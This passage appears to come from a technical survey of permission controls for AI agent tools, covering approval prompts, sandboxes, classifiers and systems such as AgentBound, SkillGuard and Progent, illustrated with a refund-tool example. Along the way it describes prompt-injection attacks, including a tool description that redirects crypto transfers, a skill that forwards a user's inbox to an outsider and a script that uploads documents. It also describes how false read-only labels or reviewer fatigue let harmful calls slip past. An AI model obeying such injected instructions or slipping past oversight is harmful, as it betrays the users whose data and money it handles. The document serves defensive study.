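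The drawback, shown in the last column, is that users would be asked about harmless tools in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. That figure covers only tools the extractor flagged as looking dangerous, so it doesn't show how often users would have to approve ordinary searches. The rule gives tool authors a reason to mark harmless tools accurately, which could lower the figure, but it also gives dishonest authors a reason to mark harmful tools as safe.

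Making every server refuse would eliminate unapproved calls but make many tools unusable. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call in the host and the server would still refuse it, because the server can't detect the approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts could declare that they obtain human approval. A server would then need to refuse a call only if nobody had asked the user to approve it. The server would have to trust the host's declaration, but the user at least chose the host.

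### How people respond to prompts

A prompt protects users only if they read it, and Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether they did. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many requests.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor replace one prompt in each of 1,053 testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

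Fatigue explains only part of this failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so asking less often wouldn't be enough to make prompts reliable. But the testers were working in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, and Anthropic used the study to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier.

Taken at face value, the result means the cautious default is much less useful. If hosts asked for approval on 95% of destructive tools, and people rejected 13.6% of the dangerous calls they saw, the prompts would stop only about 13% of dangerous calls.

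People did much better in a smaller experiment with plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in everyday language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request. The experiment doesn't show whether the wording made the difference, and 18 prompts are too few to show how fatigue would affect people over a long working day.

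Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Selection may explain part of that approval rate, because anyone who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

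Such rules also depend on knowing what each tool does. A language model that classified tools from their names, descriptions and argument schemas missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Accurate declarations of each tool's effects would make this classification unnecessary.

More prompts could even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first and then tires. If ℓ is the number of requests so far and *C* the number the reviewer can handle, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

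*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls to 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way and that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's figures support the decline but not the second assumption.

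Prompts can also fail because they don't tell the user enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

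Declarations could make approval prompts more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action. An employee who reads "Refund 180 dollars; the shop can't take this back" has more information to judge the action than one who reads only `issue_refund`. In March 2026, however, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that no MCP client showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts.

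### Sandboxes, classifiers and prompts

Many developers of autonomous agents would rather confine an agent than interrupt its user. A sandbox applies the same limits to every command without depending on anyone's attention. It still applies after a refusal, when the agent may try another way to do the same thing. Codex CLI, for example, lets the agent edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking, but blocks network access and asks the user before letting the agent exceed those limits.

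Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes also can't distinguish a refund to the right customer from one to the wrong customer, since both go through the same payment provider. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a similar problem, in which agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. Someone who knows what the user wanted has to catch these mistakes.

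A classifier can take over some of this judgement. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Apollo Research, a safety company, tried to defeat it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response, but it still missed 7% of those attacks. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

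The two companies' designs differ in how much they rely on annotations. Claude Code sends each tool call to the classifier unless a permission rule has already settled it. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer model instead of the user, but OpenAI states that this model examines only calls that already need approval. Whether an MCP tool call needs approval can depend on the tool's annotations, so a tool with a false read-only label could avoid review by both the user and the model.

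The refund shop needs prompts for a few calls and firm limits for the rest. It could let the server connect only to the payment provider's address, allow order lookups, and pay refunds below 100 dollars without asking, up to a daily total. An employee would have to approve refunds of 100 dollars or more. If the shop paid 200 refunds a day and ten were that large, the employee would review ten requests instead of 200. The host would have to base this rule on the amount in each call, because the tool's annotations are the same whatever the amount.

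## Restricting a tool while it runs

Firm limits require software that checks what a tool tries to do and blocks anything outside its permissions. The tool's declaration can't set those limits alone, because the vendor would then decide how much of the shop's money and data its own tool may use. The shop and the person who starts the tool must also help set the limits.

### Intersecting three lists

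Let *R* be the permissions that the declaration requests, *O* those that the operator allows and *U* those that the user grants. The runtime computes

*E* = *R* ∩ *O* ∩ *U*

and lets an access through only if it is in *E*. Where a permission has a scope, such as a folder or an amount, only the part common to all three lists remains. In the shop, *U* comes from the employee who starts the refund server, since the customer shouldn't be granting anything.

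| Permission | Tool requests | Shop allows | Employee grants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund per order | 200 dollars | 150 dollars | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |
| Network | `api.payments.example` | Payment provider and courier | `api.payments.example` | `api.payments.example` |
| Secrets | Payment key | Payment key and courier key | Payment key | Payment key |
| Files | None | Refunds folder | None | None |

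Suppose the installed version still has the line that sends each refund's amount and the customer's email address to an undeclared analytics service. A 40-dollar refund would then go as follows:

1. The host compares 40 with 100 and forwards the call.
2. The server connects to `api.payments.example`. That address is in *E*, so the sandbox allows the connection and the provider pays.
3. The server tries to connect to `stats.analytics.example`. The address isn't in *R*, so it can't be in *E*, and the sandbox blocks the connection.
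4. The server's code receives a network error. If the developer wrote the code to ignore analytics failures, the server reports a successful refund. If the code treats every error as a failed refund, the model may try again after the customer has already received the money.

To avoid paying twice, the server should reuse the original request ID for any retry, as the safety block already requires after a timeout.

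If the vendor had declared the analytics service, the address would be in *R* but not in *O*, and the sandbox would still block it. The declaration would be useful, though, because the shop would learn about the transfer before starting the server.

The runtime must treat a missing list as empty, or a vendor could avoid the ceiling by declaring nothing. It must also take *R* from the approved version. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system that checks a skill against its audited record each time an agent loads it, then enforces the permissions in that record. The local check took at most half a millisecond, but a complete lookup averaged 52 to 158 milliseconds, depending on where the record was stored.

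### AgentBound's manifest and sandbox

AgentBound, a system by Bühler and colleagues, applies this approach to MCP servers that run on the user's machine. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes an unrelated framework with the same name, which the results below do not cover.

AgentBound turns a declaration into a limit in three steps:

1. **The manifest.** The server's developer writes a short description and picks from a list of 18 capabilities, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files and `mcp.ac.network.client` for outgoing connections. These are kinds of access, without particular folders or hosts.
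2. **Permissions at launch.** The agent turns each capability into something concrete, such as one folder with read-only access or one web address, and the user approves it in a dialog. If the agent asks for a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, AgentBound aborts. Developers can put permissions that never change in the manifest, but the user has to approve changeable ones, such as folders, at every launch.
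3. **The sandbox.** AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that begins without any privileges. It makes only the approved folders and environment variables available, and a firewall blocks connections to all other hosts.

The manifest for `issue_refund` would request outgoing connections and permission to read environment variables, where the payment key is stored. Since "outgoing connections" also covers the analytics service, the manifest alone wouldn't stop the unwanted transfer. The employee would stop it at launch by approving only the payment provider's address. AgentBound has no capability for payments, so it couldn't enforce the 100-dollar limit.

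The firewall has two weaknesses. The container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall takes effect, so a malicious installation script could use the open network. The second weakness is that AgentBound then looks up each approved host's IP address and allows traffic to that address. Unrelated websites often share an address, so the rule may let through more than the user approved. It may also block the payment provider if the provider's address changes while the server is running.

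### How accurate the generated manifests are

Few developers have written such manifests, so the researchers generated them with language models. They managed to download 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in the PulseMCP directory. One model drafted five manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and a stronger model merged the drafts. According to the results, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing connections, 79.6% needed to read environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files.

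The researchers then asked the developers of 96 servers to review their manifests. Judging by the paper's percentages, 25 replied, of whom 17 accepted the manifest unchanged, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% therefore matches 17 of the 21 developers who reached a verdict. Those 21 are fewer than a quarter of the developers contacted, and some may have approved a plausible list without checking it closely.

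No developer reported a missing capability, but the researchers found some when two of them wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand and compared them with the generated ones. The generated manifests matched 28 of these exactly. The other 20 had 29 differences, 23 of which were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. If the manifest were enforced, an omission like this could stop the server from working. The paper reports about 96% accuracy for this comparison, but that figure also counts every capability that a server didn't need and the manifest correctly omitted.

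### What AgentBound blocked and missed

The researchers tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked the attacks on nine of them, though one only partly. One server, for Google Maps, assembled an attacker's address from numerical character codes while running. A reviewer searching the code for web addresses would have missed it, but the firewall acts on the actual connection.

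The five misses had different causes:

- A server for telling the time had a description that told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. The transfers themselves were permitted.
- One server was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The server needed the database for its normal work.
- Two attacks manipulated only the model.
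- One exploited a flaw that didn't involve files, the network or other system resources.

AgentBound therefore stopped the attacks that needed access outside the approved permissions, as it was designed to. Fourteen selected examples can't show what share of attacks in a real store would need such access.

The sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. Servers also took up to about 0.4 seconds longer to start, not counting package installation. Both delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

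### SkillGuard's permission checks

A skill is harder to put in its own container, because the agent follows the skill's instructions using its ordinary tools. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the agent's tool calls against the skill's permissions. It uses hooks, which are points where an agent such as Claude Code lets other software run, so the agent needs no changes.

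1. **Declare.** The skill's manifest lists its permissions. Each entry has a capability, one of three effects (`allow`, `confirm` or `deny`) and optional constraints, such as a folder or a forbidden command pattern.
2. **Load.** SkillGuard adds these entries to the session's permissions, which start with the workspace's defaults.
3. **Check.** Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which capability the call needs and looks for a matching entry.
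4. **Ask.** If the entry's effect is `confirm`, the user can allow the call once, allow such calls for the session or deny the call. An approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so approving changes in one folder doesn't open the others.
5. **Inspect shell commands.** A command such as `python3 backup.py` shows little about what it will do. A helper model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, then lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks each of these too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

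In the paper's example, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step runs a script that uploads the document to the attacker's server. The helper model finds that the script sends data to the web, which the manifest doesn't declare, so SkillGuard blocks it.

The paper is inconsistent about how SkillGuard handles undeclared capabilities. One passage says the user decides, and another says SkillGuard blocks the call, which is what it did in the tests.

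### What the SkillGuard figures measure

To test the permission list, Pan and colleagues examined 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and found that 784 contained instructions to act on a specific resource, such as a file or a web page. The list had a category for 1,407 of the 1,408 resources mentioned. This shows that skill authors could describe almost everything these skills use, but not that SkillGuard would protect it. Broad categories also make high coverage easier, since "file" covers both a shopping list and a payroll.

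The attack tests used 50 skills from the benchmark SkillInject, each with one attack disguised as a normal step and another inserted openly. The table gives the number of successful attacks without and with SkillGuard, out of 50 for each agent:

| Agent | Disguised attacks | Obvious attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 |
| Codex CLI | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
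| All three | 53 → 31 (35.3% → 20.7%) | 55 → 27 (36.7% → 18.0%) |

Many attacks still succeeded because they needed only permissions the skill already had. In one, a skill for sending email told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outsider. Forwarding uses the same permissions as ordinary sending. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document it was allowed to edit.

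Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular domains. This would stop uploads to an attacker's website, but not necessarily the forwarding attack, since the forwarded emails go through the same trusted email service as legitimate ones. SkillGuard would also need to check the recipient.

The researchers approved every declared permission automatically, so SkillGuard might do better with attentive users. The studies of approval prompts give little reason to expect that attention, though. SkillGuard might also do worse against real attackers, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the safe versions of the skills. An attacker who publishes a skill also writes its manifest and could declare the permission to upload files.

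SkillGuard increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI took almost twice as long per run, while Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop after a refusal. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. The entire drop came from Codex CLI, which completed 32 of 41 tasks, down from 40.

### Progent's rules for each task

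A skill's manifest has to cover everything the skill might be used for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses rules written for the user's current task. For the broken kettle, a rule could allow `issue_refund` only if the order number is 1001 and the amount is at most 40 dollars. Progent applies `forbid` rules first, then `allow` rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can also specify whether to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message after a refusal.

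A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Since a prompt injection could influence those changes, a separate program called a solver compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of changes did.

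Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. The researchers automatically approved every change to the rules in these tests, so the solver's check wasn't responsible for the improvement. Even when they kept the first set of rules throughout, the success rate on AgentDojo fell to 2.5%.

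These results aren't directly comparable with SkillGuard's because the attacks were different. Progent's rules can be narrower than SkillGuard's. For example, a rule that allows messages only to Alice would stop an agent from forwarding the inbox to a stranger. But the operator depends on a model to predict what each task needs, and the rules don't come from the tool author's declaration.

Progent also lets several parties set policies, but it ranks the policies instead of intersecting them. If the shop's policy explicitly allows refunds up to 150 dollars, Progent doesn't check the employee's lower-ranked limit of 100 dollars for those refunds. The shop can avoid this by forbidding refunds above 150 dollars and leaving smaller ones undecided. Progent then checks the employee's policy too, and both limits apply.

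### What each kind of check can detect

SkillGuard and Progent check tool calls, while AgentBound limits what a running program can reach through the operating system. Each kind of check misses things that the other can detect:

| Event | Check on the tool call | Operating-system limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model requests a 500-dollar refund | Can refuse, because the amount is in the call | Can't detect it, because the connection is encrypted and goes to a permitted host |
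| The server contacts the analytics service | Can't detect it, because the call mentions only a refund | Can refuse, because the address isn't permitted |
| The agent runs a script that deletes files | Has only the command, unless it also analyses the script | Can refuse each deletion |
| The model enters the wrong order number | Can refuse only if a rule contains the right number | Can't detect it |

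A flaw in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, shows how a harmless-looking call can expose private files. The server's `git_add` tool selects files to include in the next saved version of a project. An attacker's text could lead the model to select a password file outside the project, and a second call to display the selected changes would then return the passwords. The user's approval of the calls did not limit the server process, which could read all of the user's files.

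Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, confirmed 150 cases in which a tool went beyond its apparent purpose in this way. For each case, they ran the attack without a sandbox, ran a harmless request inside a sandbox that allowed access only to the files the tool needed, and then repeated the attack inside that sandbox. The sandbox stopped all 150 attacks, but a case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack, so the result shows that sandboxes can stop such attacks but doesn't measure how often they do.

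Checking the file path in the call would catch some of these attacks, but such checks are easy to get wrong. Another MCP server, for managing files, checked only that each path began with the permitted folder's path, so permission to use `/refunds` would also have given access to `/refunds-old`.

Operating-system limits can't express every rule either. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of these, 45% concerned events that the operating system can observe, such as running a program or opening a connection. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning, communication or style.

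Even for observable events, an ordinary sandbox controls access to resources and can't enforce a rule such as "run the tests before committing". ActPlane can, because it keeps track of earlier events. It also applies the rule to a commit hidden in a script, which a check on tool calls would miss. It returns the reason for a refusal to the agent, whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only an error code. In 361 simulated personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. On agents' ordinary work, it added 1.9% to the running time. However, a rule about the `git` program wouldn't catch a different program that does the same job.

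Using both kinds of check therefore makes sense. The coding agent described in *From Translation to Superset* (2026) first checks each tool call against a policy, then gets approval from a person or an automated reviewer, and finally runs the tool in a sandbox. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes linking the two kinds of check more closely, so that the check on the call produces a list of permitted operations, which the operating system enforces on the tool and every program it starts.

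Research has concentrated on tool calls. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 defences and found that 11 controlled tool calls but only two dealt with containing the running code. None of the ten benchmarks it examined tested whether tools went beyond their declared scope, so results on those benchmarks can't show how well a system enforces declarations.

### Harm within the granted permissions

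None of these limits stops a tool from using a permitted action wrongly, such as by refunding another customer's order. Narrower permissions reduce the possible loss but can't remove it, because the tool needs some permissions to do its job.

One remedy, proposed in *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), is a signed pass that approves a single exact request and soon expires. In the shop, an employee would approve a 40-dollar refund for order 1001. Just before the host sent the request, a gate would compare it with the pass and mark the pass as used. A request for 140 dollars, or a second request for 40, would fail. The pass controls only what the host sends, so the shop would still have to check with the provider what the server paid. The pass also doesn't help if the employee approves a refund that the customer shouldn't get.

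For skills, Wu and colleagues use SkillScope's findings to rewrite the skill. An action that some requests don't need, such as sending a report to Telegram, becomes available only when the request calls for it. In their tests, this cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent could still complete all the legitimate tasks. Where the action came from written instructions, the new condition is presumably also text that the model has to follow, which would make it weaker than a check in the host.

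### Shells and other general-purpose tools

A declaration gives little information about what a tool will do if the tool can run any command. If a skill's declaration lists shell access, that permission covers reading and deleting files, contacting the network and starting other programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents use everything from simple command-line tools to full programming languages, which makes it hard to check every way of performing an operation.

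SkillGuard's helper model tries to recover the missing detail by reading the command, but it may misjudge a long script and can't read code that the script downloads later. A sandbox avoids both problems because it doesn't have to predict what the command will do.

The sandbox has to contain all of the agent's tools, however. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the agent IronClaw sandboxes direct tool calls but not calls that go through an MCP server. By contrast, when Progent runs as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, it can't check tools built into the agent. If one of those is a shell, the model could use it to get around Progent's rules.

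Putting the whole agent in one sandbox, as NemoClaw does, closes most of these gaps, but the sandbox has to allow everything that any of the tools needs. The refund tool and the shell would each get the other's permissions, so the shell could contact the payment provider and perhaps read the payment key. The shop should therefore run the refund server in its own sandbox or not give its support agent a shell.

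### Remote servers

If the refund server runs on the vendor's computers, the shop can't put it in a sandbox. The host can check what it sends to the server and what comes back, but the server's connection to the analytics service would run from the vendor's network to another company's without passing through any software at the shop. Researchers have the same difficulty, and Huang and colleagues left hosted servers out of their tests because they couldn't reproduce the systems those servers run on.

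*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains that encryption protects data in transit and confirms which server the host has reached, and that a separate standard, OAuth, covers the user's permission to use the server. Neither shows what the server's code does with a request.

The shop also depends on the vendor to decide who may use the tool. Android checks apps' access to protected resources centrally, but according to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), each MCP server must provide its own authorisation. Some servers don't check at all, and many check once and then accept later calls without verifying who is making them.

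That leaves the shop with controls on its own side:

- **Which servers the host may use.** The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains how an organisation can restrict the MCP servers that Claude Code loads. The list of allowed servers is only advisory until the organisation locks it, and it should identify remote servers by address, not by name.
- **What the host sends.** If the refund tool needs only an order number and an amount, the host shouldn't include the customer's email address. The vendor can't pass on data that it never receives.
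- **What the server's credentials permit.** The shop could give the vendor a payment key that works only for refunds, with a daily limit set by the payment provider. That limit would apply even if the vendor removed every check from its own code.

### What can enforce each line of the refund block

The table includes both the effects that the refund tool's developer declared and the testable safety block. "None" means no component can enforce the line, although a person may be able to check it.

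| Line | Server on the shop's machine | Remote server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `version: 2.3.0` | Runtime, by comparing the package's hash | None |
| `owner` | None | None |
| `pay`, at most 200 dollars per call | Host for the amount requested; payment provider for the amount paid, if the account has such a limit | The same |
| `net.egress: api.payments.example` | Sandbox | None |
| `reads: order_and_payment_records` | Order database, through the rights of the server's account | Order database, but only for access, not for later use |
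| P1, no full card numbers | Server; host, by masking numbers before the model receives the result | Host, but only for results that return to the shop |
| P2 and `max_per_order`, at most 200 dollars per order | Server; host, if it keeps a total for each order | Host, for the amounts requested |
| Mitigation, P2 holds for simultaneous calls | Server; host, by forwarding one refund per order at a time | Host, in the same way |
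| `passed_on_version: 2.3.0` | None, because it records a past test | None |
| `over_cap` | Host, by ending the agent's turn and alerting an employee | Host |
| `refund_history_unavailable` | Server refuses; host alerts an employee | Host, if it keeps its own refund history |
| `payment_timeout` | Server reuses the request ID; payment provider rejects the duplicate | Payment provider, if the vendor's server reuses the ID |
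| `no_employee_available` | Host, by keeping the request pending | Host |
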